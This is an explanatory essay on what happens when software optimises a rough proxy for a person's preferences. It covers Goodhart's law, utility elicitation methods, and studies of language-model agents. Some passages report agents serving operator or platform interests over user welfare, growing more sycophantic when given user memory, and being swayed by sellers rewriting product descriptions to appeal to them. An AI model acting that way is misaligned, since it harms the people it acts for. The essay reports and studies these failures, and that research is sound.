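# Optimising a rough approximation of a person's utility function

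## What it means to hand a program an approximation of your preferences

A lot of software chooses things on a person's behalf, such as a route, a portfolio or a hotel. No such program can take account of everything the person cares about, so it scores each possible outcome with a function that only approximates their preferences, and looks for the outcome with the highest score. The function might be a weighted sum that an engineer wrote, a model fitted to the person's past choices, or a plain instruction in English. Decision theorists, economists and AI safety researchers have studied what happens when a program maximises such an approximation.

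In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, the economists Ellis and Huang (2026) describe a traveller who asks an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out but didn't think of. Ellis and Huang attribute this to the traveller's difficulty in spelling out a preference. It can happen even if the agent has no contrary preferences of its own. They go on to test whether people convey their preferences better by writing instructions or by making choices.

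One remedy is to have the agent ask before it pays, which would have saved the traveller, provided they read the itinerary. People seem to want this kind of check. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) studied how adults would like to use AI agents in 45 everyday scenarios. Their written answers tended to favour letting the AI do much of a task while a human kept oversight, approval or the final decision.

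Any system of this kind has four parts. The *principal* is the person the program acts for, here the traveller. The *proxy utility function*, or proxy (U), is the scoring rule that stands in for what the principal wants. Here it considers only the fare, and lower fares score higher. The *search* looks through the options for one with a high score. It could be a database query sorted by price or an agent that spends an hour combining tickets from several airlines. The *action* is what the program then does, such as paying.

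The program does not contain the principal's *true utility* (V), the function, if one exists, that would score outcomes as the principal actually values them. The layover ticket scores very well on U and badly on V. Nothing went wrong in the search. It found the cheapest ticket it considered, and a more thorough search might well have found a cheaper one with a longer wait.

### Utility functions

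A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Contemporary decision theorists usually treat the number as a measure of preference, not of pleasure or money. If the program knows exactly what each option will lead to, only the order of the numbers matters. Scoring three itineraries 1, 2 and 3 leads to the same purchase as scoring them 1, 50 and 51.

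But flights run late and connections fail, so the program is choosing between gambles, and the gaps between the numbers matter as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Being dry with free hands has utility 10, being dry but carrying an umbrella has 5, and getting wet has 0. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Taking the umbrella gives 5 for certain and leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so it is better to take it. If the three utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella gives 4 and leaving it gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so it is better to leave it. A proxy could therefore rank every outcome as the principal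 would and still choose badly under risk.

Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, developed a standard way to measure the gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains it with holiday destinations, but it works just as well with flights. The layover ticket is the worst option, an ordinary ticket is the middle one, and the ordinary ticket with a free upgrade to business class is the best. The traveller is offered either the ordinary ticket for certain or a lottery between the best and the worst, and the odds are adjusted until the traveller has no preference between the two. If that happens when the chance of the upgrade is 3/4, the ordinary ticket has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where the worst option is 0 and the best is 1.

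The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If the scale had run from 1 to 5, the ordinary ticket would have scored 4, and the new function would be 4u + 1, where u is the old one. In general, if u represents someone's preferences, then so does a·u + b, for any positive a and any b, and both functions rank all gambles in the same order. Decision theorists therefore call a utility function unique only up to scale and zero point, the same two respects in which Celsius and Fahrenheit differ. A utility of 0.75 therefore means nothing by itself, and comparing the traveller's 0.75 with a companion's requires further assumptions.

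The construction also assumes that the person can compare any two options. That seems safe enough for plane tickets, but much less safe when the options are very different, as in the encyclopedia's example of teaching two more people to read versus helping two more people reach the age of sixty.

Even where V exists, nobody can write their own down in full, partly because it is too large. An itinerary has a fare, a departure time, an airline, a number of connections, a risk of delay and so on. Ten features with five possible levels each give 5^10 combinations, nearly ten million, and the traveller would have to give the program a number for each. *Factored Utility*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes the usual shortcut, which is to score each feature separately and add up the scores. This takes only fifty numbers, but it assumes that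 the features contribute independently. Often they don't. For example, a six-hour wait is much worse at two in the morning than at noon.

The other, probably more serious, reason is that the traveller has no list of features to begin with. People who ask for the cheapest flight have not considered whether they would accept a night on an airport floor.

*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002) points out that the best decision in a given situation usually doesn't depend on all of V, for instance because some outcomes cannot occur there. If every ticket on sale had a layover of two or three hours, "cheapest" would be a good instruction. Whether a proxy is good enough thus depends partly on which options the search can reach.

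### Three kinds of proxy

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* distinguishes three ways a proxy can depart from true utility. It may leave out features that matter. It may include the right features but combine them too simply, for example by giving them the wrong weights. Or it may measure a different quantity that the designer believes is correlated with what matters.

To see all three in the flight example, suppose the traveller cares only about the fare and the travel time, and would pay $30 to save an hour. Two tickets are on sale. One costs $1,100 and takes 62 hours with one stop, and the other costs $1,350 and takes 24 hours with two stops. Lower scores are better here.

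| Scoring rule | 62-hour ticket | 24-hour ticket | Program buys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True utility: fare plus $30 an hour | 2,960 | 2,070 | 24-hour |
| Omits a feature: fare only | 1,100 | 1,350 | 62-hour |
| Wrong weight: fare plus $5 an hour | 1,410 | 1,470 | 62-hour |
| Correlated quantity: number of stops | 1 | 2 | 62-hour |

All three proxies pick the wrong ticket, but some are easier to fix than others. Any weight on travelling time above about $6.60 an hour would have picked the right one, so a designer who guessed $10 would have been wrong by a factor of three and still got the right ticket. A weight can therefore be quite wrong without changing the choice, at least when the options are far apart. The fare-only rule has no weight to correct, so somebody has to notice that it leaves out travelling time. Counting stops works as long as trips with fewer stops are also quicker,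 which may be true of most tickets but false of the one the search finds.

Neth focuses on proxies that leave out features, partly because they arise naturally from the limits of measurement (schools measure test scores, and people who want to be healthy count steps) and partly because there is a theorem about what maximisation does to the omitted features. He also adopts the term *proxy failure* for cases where true utility falls as the proxy is increased.

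### Optimisation pressure and Goodhart's law

The harm from a flawed proxy depends on how hard the program searches. *Optimisation pressure* is how far the search moves outcomes from the *base distribution*, which is the spread of outcomes before any optimisation. For the traveller, the base distribution could come from drawing a ticket at random from everything on sale.

Suppose one itinerary in every thousand is cheaper than any ordinary ticket but has a two-day layover. A program that draws ten itineraries at random and buys the cheapest has about a 1% chance of buying one of these. It nearly always helps the traveller, since the cheapest of ten ordinary tickets costs less than a random one. A program that draws 10,000 has a more than 99.99% chance of buying an itinerary with the two-day layover. Both programs use the same proxy, so anyone who tested it only on the first would probably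 have concluded that it worked.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of unsolved problems in the theory of agents, singles out this sort of breakdown as especially worrying because there may be no sign of it when optimisation is weak. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which concerns programs that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, puts optimisation pressure on a scale from 0 to 1. Its simplest measure of the damage is how far the true reward falls between the pressure at which it is highest and the maximum pressure.

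The name in that title comes from monetary policy. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, estimated how the public's demand for money varied with incomes and interest rates, and found a relationship that looked quite stable. The Bank used this as one argument for dropping its direct controls on lending, since a stable relationship would let it keep the money supply in check with interest rates alone. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the equation for broad money failed within a couple of years of his estimating it. He thought this was largely because the new regime had encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering much more attractive rates. Similar equations performed badly in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and the worst failure was almost always in the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred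 indicator.

Goodhart turned this into a joke in a footnote for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. The usual version is: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." His own recollection in 1997 is worded slightly differently and refers to governments. The popular version is broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) was about the auditing of British universities. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) records that Goodhart later referred to her phrasing in an encyclopedia entry on the law.

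AI researchers use "Goodhart's law" for both cases, but the causes differ. Goodhart's equation stopped holding because the banks changed their behaviour in response to the new rules. In the flight example, the airlines would have sold the same tickets at the same prices anyway, and the harm comes entirely from the program selecting an unusual one.

Goodhart's law is also not strictly a law. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) distinguishes cases where increasing the proxy makes the goal worse from cases where it stops helping, or keeps helping however far the proxy is increased.

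### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an early thought experiment about this problem. He imagines the Outcome Pump, a device with a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. The user can also supply a "future function", which sets how likely a reset is for each possible future. If the function gives heads a 99% chance of a reset and tails a 1% chance, a fair coin will land tails 99 times in 100. The device has no mind and does not understand English.

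Your elderly mother is inside a burning building, and you are in a wheelchair and cannot go in after her. You point the device's scanner at a photograph of her and define the future function as her distance from the centre of the building, so that a greater distance makes a reset less likely. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, which rapidly increases her distance from the centre.

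The Pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and every future function automatically counts a press of the button as a terrible outcome. The button doesn't help, because a future in which a burning beam crushes you before you can press it also scores well. Forbidding explosions doesn't help either, because then your mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky lists other things you would care about if they came up, including burns, trauma, the family dog and the lives of bystanders, and concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". His explanation of why the original wish sounded safe also fits the traveller: people never even consider plans they would find appalling, so they don't think to rule them out.

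The conclusion seems too strong, because the story relies on a great deal of optimisation pressure. The Pump only reweights what might have happened anyway. Suppose firemen had one chance in ten of reaching your mother, and the gas main had one chance in a million of exploding. The explosion becomes more likely than the rescue only if it is more than 100,000 times as likely to avoid a reset. With a less steep future function, the firemen would usually have rescued her, even with the same crude measure of distance. Yudkowsky does have a steep function in mind, though, which pushes for outcomes that score as high as possible.

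In 2024 he added a note to the post, complaining that people had misread it as a prediction that advanced AI would be unable to understand human values. He wrote that the argument is about how much information it takes to specify what a system should want, not about what the system could predict or understand. The flight agent, for example, might correctly predict that the traveller will hate the layover, but if its search scores only the fare, it will still buy the ticket.

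## How a person's preferences are turned into a function

The flight agent scored only the fare because the traveller mentioned nothing else. To build a better scoring rule, a designer would choose which features to count and a formula that combines them, get information about the traveller's preferences, fit the numbers in the formula to that information, and test the result on new choices. Decision analysts have worked roughly this way since the 1970s. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, called measuring the decision maker's preferences the weakest link in analysing problems with several objectives. Modellers already had reasonable ways to estimate each option's results, but they usually left the decision maker to weigh those results informally.

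Each step loses some information about the traveller, and the test at the end detects only part of the loss.

### Choosing the features

A feature that nobody lists has no effect on the score, however many questions the traveller answers later. The listed features often stand in for something else. Panchal's *Multi-attribute Utility Theory* takes an example from the standard textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, in which a fire department wants to reduce deaths, injuries, property damage and public anxiety. The features in the department's utility function are the arrival times of three fire engines and two ladder trucks. The department can time every vehicle, but it would struggle to say how many lives a new dispatch policy will save. The function works as long as earlier arrivals lead to fewer deaths.

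The designer also has to decide what the features describe. Surveys about organ transplants often ask people which of two patients should come first. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, object that this confuses means with ends, because people judge the allocation mechanism instead of its results. For US heart transplants, they used six features of the whole system: the average years of life gained per donor, one-year survival among waiting patients who receive no transplant, the share of waiting patients who get a heart within a year, the transplant rates of two disadvantaged groups (people from poor areas and people who are biologically hard to match), and the average distance a heart travels. The features don't include cost, so a change in cost alone would not affect a policy's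 score.

### Adding the features up

The usual shortcut, scoring each feature separately and adding up the scores, is Keeney and Raiffa's *additive utility function*:

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = k₁u₁(x₁) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ)

Each uᵢ runs from 0 at the worst level of the feature to 1 at the best, and the weights kᵢ are positive and add up to 1. The designer therefore needs one curve and one weight per feature.

In the simplest case, all the curves are straight lines and the program can work in dollars. Suppose the traveller says that saving 10 hours is worth $300, or $30 an hour. A $1,100 flight that takes 26 hours then has a total cost of 1,100 + 26 × 30 = $1,880, and a $900 flight that takes 40 hours comes to 900 + 40 × 30 = $2,100. The first is better by $220, though a proxy based only on price would rank the second higher.

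The calculation uses one answer to set the same value for every hour of every trip. But the traveller might pay $300 to cut a trip from 40 hours to 30 and only $100 to cut it from 30 to 20, and a straight line can't represent both.

Weights are also easy to misread because they depend on the range of each attribute. Suppose a traveller would pay up to $300 more to save 10 hours, fares run from $800 to $1,800, and trips take from 20 to 60 hours. Then $300 is 0.3 of the fare range and 10 hours is 0.25 of the time range, so 0.3 × k(fare) = 0.25 × k(time), which gives weights of about 0.45 for fare and 0.55 for time. If the longest trip on sale took 30 hours, time would have a weight of only 0.23, even though the traveller's preferences were the same. Asking someone to rate the importance of travel time out of ten is therefore not much use unless the program knows which range of times they have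 in mind.

The additive form is correct only if the features satisfy *additive independence*. Panchal's test for this compares two coin tosses. In the flight example, the first toss gives the traveller either a one-hour wait at noon or a six-hour wait at two in the morning. The second gives either a one-hour wait at two in the morning or a six-hour wait at noon. Both tosses have a 50% chance of a long wait and a 50% chance of a night-time wait, so every additive function gives them the same expected utility. But many travellers would prefer the second toss, because it rules out a long wait at night. No choice of weights can represent that preference, so the designer would have to add a feature for long waits at night or use a different formula.

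A weaker condition is *utility independence*, which requires that a person's attitude to gambles on one feature doesn't depend on the level of the others. The fire department's analysts can check it by asking what certain arrival time for the first ladder truck is as good as an even chance of one minute or five, first with the second truck's arrival fixed at six minutes and then with it fixed at eight. The answer should be the same. If each truck's arrival time is utility independent of the other's, the function needs just one extra term, which multiplies the two scores together. In Panchal's example it is:

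u = 0.66u₁ + 0.19u₂ − 0.15u₁u₂

Here each score runs from 0 for immediate arrival to −1 for a delay of twenty minutes. If the first truck arrives immediately, the second truck's score has a weight of 0.19. If the first takes twenty minutes, the weight rises to 0.19 + 0.15 = 0.34. The increase makes sense because a second truck matters more when the first is late. An additive function would have to use the same weight in both situations.

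Designers mostly use additive functions anyway. Keeney thought additive and multiplicative forms were the only practical ones for about four or more features, and that they might be good approximations even where the conditions fail somewhat. There is also a theoretical reason to want a simple form. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if one can assume only that more of each feature is no worse, the information needed to find the best outcome for just two people can grow exponentially with the number of features.

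### Attitudes to risk

The $300 answer concerns trips of known length, so it doesn't show whether the traveller would risk a tight connection. The designer can find this out with von Neumann and Morgenstern's lottery method, which practitioners call the *standard gamble*.

Suppose a 20-hour trip has utility 1, a 60-hour trip has utility 0, and the traveller has no preference between a certain 40-hour trip and a gamble with a 70% chance of 20 hours and a 30% chance of 60. The 40-hour trip then has utility 0.7. If utility fell in a straight line between 20 and 60 hours, it would be 0.5.

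The difference can change which ticket the program buys. Say a tight connection gives a 60% chance of arriving in 20 hours and a 40% chance of arriving in 60, so its expected utility is 0.6. The program would choose it over the certain 40-hour trip if it used the straight-line function, but not if it used the function from the standard gamble. The tight connection averages 36 hours, so this traveller accepts four extra hours on average to avoid the risk.

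Health economists use the same method, the standard gamble, to assign utilities to illnesses, with full health as the best outcome and death as the worst. In the example in *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years*, the illness gets a utility of 0.8. In a rival method, the time trade-off, respondents say how many healthy years are as good as ten years with the illness, and an answer of seven gives a utility of 0.7. *Overcoming inherent problems of preference-based techniques for measuring health benefits* points out that the standard gamble, unlike the time trade-off, includes the respondent's attitude to risk. The same person could therefore give the same illness a different utility under each method, even if their preferences stayed the same.

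The standard gamble also relies on people handling probabilities as expected utility theory assumes. According to *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health*, people systematically fail to do this, and many have difficulty with probabilities in general. The traveller's 0.7 might reflect both a dislike of long trips and a vague sense of what a 70% chance is like.

In practice, analysts ask about a few gambles and assume a shape for the rest of the curve. For the first ladder truck in the fire example, Panchal uses an exponential curve with end points fixed at zero and twenty minutes. The respondent says that a guaranteed arrival in 4.5 minutes is as good as an even chance of one minute or seven, and that answer determines the rest of the curve. Nobody was asked about a fifteen-minute arrival, so its score comes from the exponential and the end points.

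### Learning from pairwise choices

Choosing between two tickets is easier than naming a probability at which one would be indifferent. But people sometimes choose the option they like less, especially when it's a close call, so the designer needs a model of their mistakes. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives the probability that someone chooses option a over option b as:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(a) − u(b)))

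Two options with equal utility each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If one option's utility is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, its chance is 95%. Language model developers use the same formula to train reward models, which are neural networks that score text, on large numbers of human comparisons.

To see how a program learns from one choice, suppose it thinks an hour is equally likely to be worth $5, $15 or $30 to the traveller. It offers the two tickets from before, $1,100 for 26 hours and $900 for 40 hours. Let one unit of utility be $100. If an hour is worth w dollars, the utility of the 26-hour ticket minus that of the 40-hour ticket is (14w − 200)/100, which comes to −1.3, 0.1 or 2.2. The traveller chooses the 26-hour ticket.

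| Value of an hour | Probability before | Chance of this choice | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 | 33% | 21% | 13% |
| $15 | 33% | 52% | 32% |
| $30 | 33% | 90% | 55% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, rescaled to add up to 100%. The program's average estimate rises from about $17 an hour to about $22. The program would then present another pair and repeat the calculation, starting from the new probabilities.

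Setting the unit at $100 makes an assumption about how consistent the traveller is. With a unit of $20, the same choice would cut the probability of $5 to about 0.1%, and the program would have trouble recovering if the traveller had clicked on the wrong ticket.

Some information never reaches the program. If both tickets have one stop, the program can't learn from the choice how much the traveller minds stops, because the stops cancel out in the subtraction. If the traveller chose the 26-hour ticket because it went through Tokyo, the program will still raise its estimate of the value of time. Asking more questions helps with the first problem, but it won't help with the second unless the program has a feature for the route.

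### From forty questions to a transplant policy

Zilberstein and colleagues carried out the whole procedure with real people, using a linear function of their six features. They asked each participant to compare pairs of results for the transplant system. For example, one result might give more years of life per donor, while the other gave more transplants to patients from poor areas. Participants could also answer that the two were too close to call. After each answer, the program discarded weights that were inconsistent with it, and it stopped when the remaining weights were close enough together.

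Twenty-six people from academic communities finished the survey. They needed between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of about 40. Each then answered ten new random questions, and the function fitted to that person predicted 75.8% of the answers. In many of the misses, the function scored the rejected option at most 0.1 higher than the chosen one. Counting these predictions as correct raises the figure to 91.2%.

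The researchers also tested whether the linear form limited the accuracy of the predictions. Thirteen participants had written explanations of their choices, and the researchers gave these to language models along with the participants' earlier answers. The best model correctly predicted 79.2% of this group's new answers, compared with 82.3% for the linear functions. The gap is only about four questions out of 130, so the language models may not be worse, but there is no sign that they captured anything the linear functions missed.

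The researchers then averaged the weights across participants and optimised an allocation policy for the result. Years of life gained had the largest weight, 0.37, and distance the smallest, 0.04. In a simulation using historical records from April to December 2019, the new policy achieved 95% of the score of an allocation with perfect foresight, while the current US policy achieved 66%. The average gain per donor rose from 4.5 years to 10.1. Hearts also travelled further, 731 miles on average instead of 610, but this lowers the score very little because distance has such a small weight.

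These percentages are measured by the fitted function, so they show that the optimiser worked. They don't show that the participants would choose the new policy, and the researchers don't report asking them. The average also may not describe many of the participants. For instance, the weight on patients who are hard to match averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16.

### Asking in conversation

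All of these methods need someone to supply the features first. Language models can be used to suggest features, and also to interpret answers that don't fit a form. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) used language models to ask people free-form questions. They found that this sometimes captured preferences more accurately than older methods such as having people label examples, and with less effort.

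A language model on its own keeps no explicit record of how uncertain it is about each preference. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) therefore paired GPT-4 with a separate program that does. GPT-4 listed ten features of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranked them by likely importance. The program kept a large set of candidate weights for these features, updated them with the Bradley–Terry formula, and selected the comparison expected to be most informative. GPT-4 then turned that comparison into an ordinary question. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose between 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles. Given the same questions and answers, the program predicted their choices better than a language model did.

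Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, go further and let the list of features grow during the conversation. Their system recommends investment portfolios. It can ask for comparisons or firm rules, and a remark such as "I love volatility" shifts the weights much as a choice would. If the person mentions something the function doesn't cover, a language model can propose a new dimension for it, but the system accepts the dimension only if it can be built from features the portfolios already have. A flight agent with this design could learn mid-conversation that the traveller hates overnight layovers if the ticket data include connection times, but it couldn't account for a fear of small planes if the data omit the type of aircraft.

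Tiwari and colleagues measured *regret*, the true utility of the best portfolio minus that of the recommended one. After one round of questions the average regret was 0.28, compared with 0.68 for the method of Handa and colleagues, and after five rounds it was 0.04. For two of the five investors it then fluctuated, and a version restricted to pairwise comparisons ended with lower regret. The results are impressive, but the test favoured the method because a language model simulated each investor, using a hidden utility function that was linear in the portfolios' features. Real investors may care about things that aren't in the catalogue, or combine features in ways that no weighted sum can represent.

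Some systems skip most of the conversation and ask a language model to estimate how much the person would pay. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such estimates agree with each other. Suppose a model estimates from a description of the traveller that they would pay at most $1,500 for the 26-hour flight and $1,200 for the 40-hour one. If the prices are $1,100 and $900, the first flight is worth $400 more to the traveller than its price, and the second $300 more. If someone then asks how much more the 26-hour flight could cost before the traveller stopped preferring it, the model's answer should be $100 to be consistent.

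Ford and colleagues asked six models both kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels. The two methods gave detectably different answers in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, and the answers favoured opposite options in 2% to 13% of comparisons. For flights, the best-fitting utility function missed the models' answers by only 2% to 5% of the price on average, but for hotels it missed by 19% to 45%. People also contradict themselves when they answer questions like these, but the study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether the models are any worse. It does show that a function fitted to a model's answers depends partly on how the designer phrased the questions.

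### Stating or showing

A program can get a person's preferences from what they say they want or from what they choose. Economists call the first *stated preference* and the second *revealed preference*. Ellis and Huang compared the two in an experiment with 267 American adults, using choices between lotteries with money prizes.

Each subject first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. With those choices still on the screen, they wrote instructions for an AI agent to make similar choices for them. They then chose from 13 new pairs. Two agents, both running on Claude Opus 4.5, tried to predict the new choices. One was given only the subject's earlier choices, and the other only the written instructions. The agents' decisions could determine the subject's bonus, so subjects had a reason to write good instructions.

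The agent that saw the choices predicted 74% of the new ones correctly, and the agent that saw the instructions predicted 71%. Ellis and Huang call this percentage the *match rate*. The gap is statistically significant but small, about 0.4 of a question out of 13. It looks larger relative to the 65% match rate of an agent with no information about the subject. The instructions added six points to that baseline, and the choices added nine.

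Answers to two questions worked as well as the written instructions if the questions were hard or came from a set designed to reveal departures from expected utility theory. Answers to two easy questions, where one lottery was clearly better, raised the match rate to only 68%. A conventional economic model did about as well as the AI agent, predicting 75% of the choices. It fitted a utility function with a single number for risk aversion, plus Bradley–Terry random errors.

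Ellis and Huang think the instructions did worse mainly because people find it hard to describe their preferences. To check, they had Claude write instructions based on each subject's 13 choices. An agent using these had a match rate of 73%, statistically indistinguishable from that of the agent that saw the choices directly, so text can convey that information. But Claude's instructions averaged about 1,500 characters, compared with about 240 for the subjects'. When Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, the main results were similar, but the instructions GPT-5.4 wrote did no better than the subjects' own.

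The choices worked better for 46% of subjects and the instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. The choices had their largest advantage among people who often departed from expected utility theory. For example, someone might prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so expected utility theory implies the same preference in both. Each additional reversal of this general type was associated with a drop in the match rate of 4.1 points for instructions and 2.6 points for choices.

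Subjects also had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Among those for whom one agent was better, 56% picked it, which is not significantly different from chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were inaccurate. Letting a product's users choose whether to describe or demonstrate their preferences might therefore help little. An agent given both kinds of information must decide which to follow when they conflict. Claude followed the written instructions in 67% of such cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%.

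It's unclear whether choices would also work better than written preferences for something like flights. In a lottery, everything that matters is on the screen, and a few choices can reveal most of a person's attitude to risk. A traveller can write "no overnight layovers" in a few seconds, whereas thirteen choices between ordinary tickets might never reveal that preference. However, the traveller in Ellis and Huang's example didn't think to write it.

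### What a match rate misses

A match rate can make a function look worse than it is. People don't always make the same choice when they face the same pair twice, so even their true utility function would score below 100%. A miss on a near tie counts as much as a miss on an important choice, although it leaves the person almost no worse off. Regret avoids this problem, but calculating it requires the true utility function, so Tiwari and colleagues could report it for simulated investors, but Ellis and Huang could not for real people.

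For a program that searches, the more worrying errors are in the other direction. Test questions usually compare typical or random options, but the program will act on the option with the highest score. Suppose again that one itinerary in a thousand is very cheap but has a two-day layover, and that a fitted function handles fares and ordinary travel times perfectly but ignores long layovers. A test with 13 random pairs contains 26 itineraries, so there is about a 97% chance that none of them has the two-day layover and the function matches all the traveller's answers. If one does appear, the function probably gets only that question wrong and still has a match rate of 92%. A program that uses this function to search 10,000 itineraries will almost certainly buy one with the layover. Asking the traveller to compare the top search result with an ordinary ticket would reveal the problem in a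 single question.

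## How a language model fills what the person did not say

Most people won't answer forty questions to book a flight. They type a sentence or two, and a language model fills in the rest from its training, whatever it can read about them, and guesswork. Written instructions did nearly as well as observed choices in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, but instructions for choosing a lottery leave out much less than instructions for booking a flight.

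The traveller's written proxy was the fare, with no mention of travelling time. Suppose the model behaves as though every hour of travel added $10 to the fare. The agent then buys the $1,350 ticket that takes 24 hours instead of the $1,100 one that takes 62, as the traveller would have done. Fare plus $10 an hour is the agent's *operational function*, even if nothing inside the model calculates that sum. The term means whatever the whole system in effect maximises, which includes the proxy and anything that the model's defaults and the operator's rules add to it.

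Defaults like this one often make a short instruction usable. But a student willing to sleep at an airport to save $250 would be worse off with this agent than with a database sorted by price.

In *Welfare-Opaque Income*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) study income tax in a world where AI agents decide how much people work. They write an agent's ranking of its options as Û + b, where Û is the agent's estimate of the person's welfare and b is everything else that affects its choice, such as the interests of the company that runs it. They also tested five language models, which picked a worker's weekly hours from a table showing a score for each option. When the prompt cast the model as a faithful assistant, all five picked the highest score every time. With other prompts, which mentioned a platform that favoured completed work, Claude still picked the highest score in 711 of 720 runs, but Qwen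 did so in only 496, sometimes choosing more hours and sometimes fewer.

A smaller experiment varied how much of the scoring rule the models could see. When the table displayed the scores, the models put the best option first in all 89 valid answers. When the prompt gave the formula but not the scores, they did so in 26 of 90, and Claude accounted for 18 of those. With neither scores nor weights, they did so in 3 of 89, which is unsurprising because they had no way to know the researchers' weights. The result with the formula is more worrying, because it suggests that someone could write their full utility function into a prompt and still get an agent that maximises something else.

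### What a shopping agent buys by default

Researchers can estimate a model's defaults the way they estimate a person's preferences, by offering it choices and fitting a function to the results. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues did this with three then-current models in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025). They showed each model a mock online shop with eight products in two rows of four, told it that the customer had no particular requirements, and asked it to choose something that would suit a typical person. They shuffled the products, randomly varied their prices, ratings, review counts and badges, and recorded almost 4,000 choices per model.

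They fitted a conditional logit, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. Its coefficients can be converted into money. For Claude Sonnet 4, an extra 0.1 stars adds 0.49 to a product's utility, and each unit of log price subtracts 1.62, so a price rise of about 35% (e^(0.49/1.62) − 1) cancels out the better rating. The table gives the price rise that would cancel out each of four advantages.

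| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

An agent shopping for a stranger can reasonably consider ratings and reviews, although many customers would be surprised to learn that their agent would pay 67% more for an extra tenth of a star. The position effect is harder to defend, since being in the top row doesn't make a stapler more useful to the customer. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. Telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge, but some of the position effect remained, so instructions apparently give customers only partial control over how the models weigh these features.

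Human shoppers also favour the top of the page, so the agents may be no worse in this respect than the people they shop for, though Allouah and colleagues didn't run a human comparison. Sellers can also exploit the agents' defaults. When another model rewrote one product's description to appeal to the agent, that product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent, but most rewrites had no significant effect.

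Defaults can also change without the customer doing anything. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top row. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found similar fragility using 60 plausible requirements that prompts might omit. Models often met the omitted requirements, but inconsistently, and their performance was more likely to drop after a model change than when the prompt stated the requirements. But putting all the requirements into one prompt lowered performance, because the models struggled to follow long and complicated instructions.

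### Guesses that look like answers

Sometimes a person's stated preference doesn't settle the question. Suppose the traveller ranks four perks from best to worst: lounge access, an extra bag, a window seat and a hot meal. The ranking doesn't determine whether the lounge and the meal are better than the bag and the window seat, because the first pair contains both the best perk and the worst.

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested four models on abstract questions of this kind. All four almost always chose the bundle with the single best item, even when that was its only item and the other bundle contained twenty. They rarely mentioned making any assumptions. Someone reading such an answer could not tell which part of the recommendation came from their own ranking and which the model had added.

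Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped, but on one type of question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 began choosing it even when the stated preferences determined the answer. An agent with this problem would keep asking the traveller questions they had already answered.

### When the agent knows who is asking

*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) points out that shopping models never observe a person's true preferences, so they infer them from prompts, earlier conversations, past behaviour and demographic data. More information should improve these guesses, but models don't always use it appropriately. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) found that agents with a memory of the user applied it to unrelated tasks. With memory, the failure rate on a test of sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user) rose from 19.3% to between about 37% and 45%. Memories also skewed the parameters that agents passed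 to other software, which for a flight agent might mean the dates or the cabin class. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) found the opposite problem. Even when a model's memory held the right preference about how to offer help, its usual way of interacting was hard to override.

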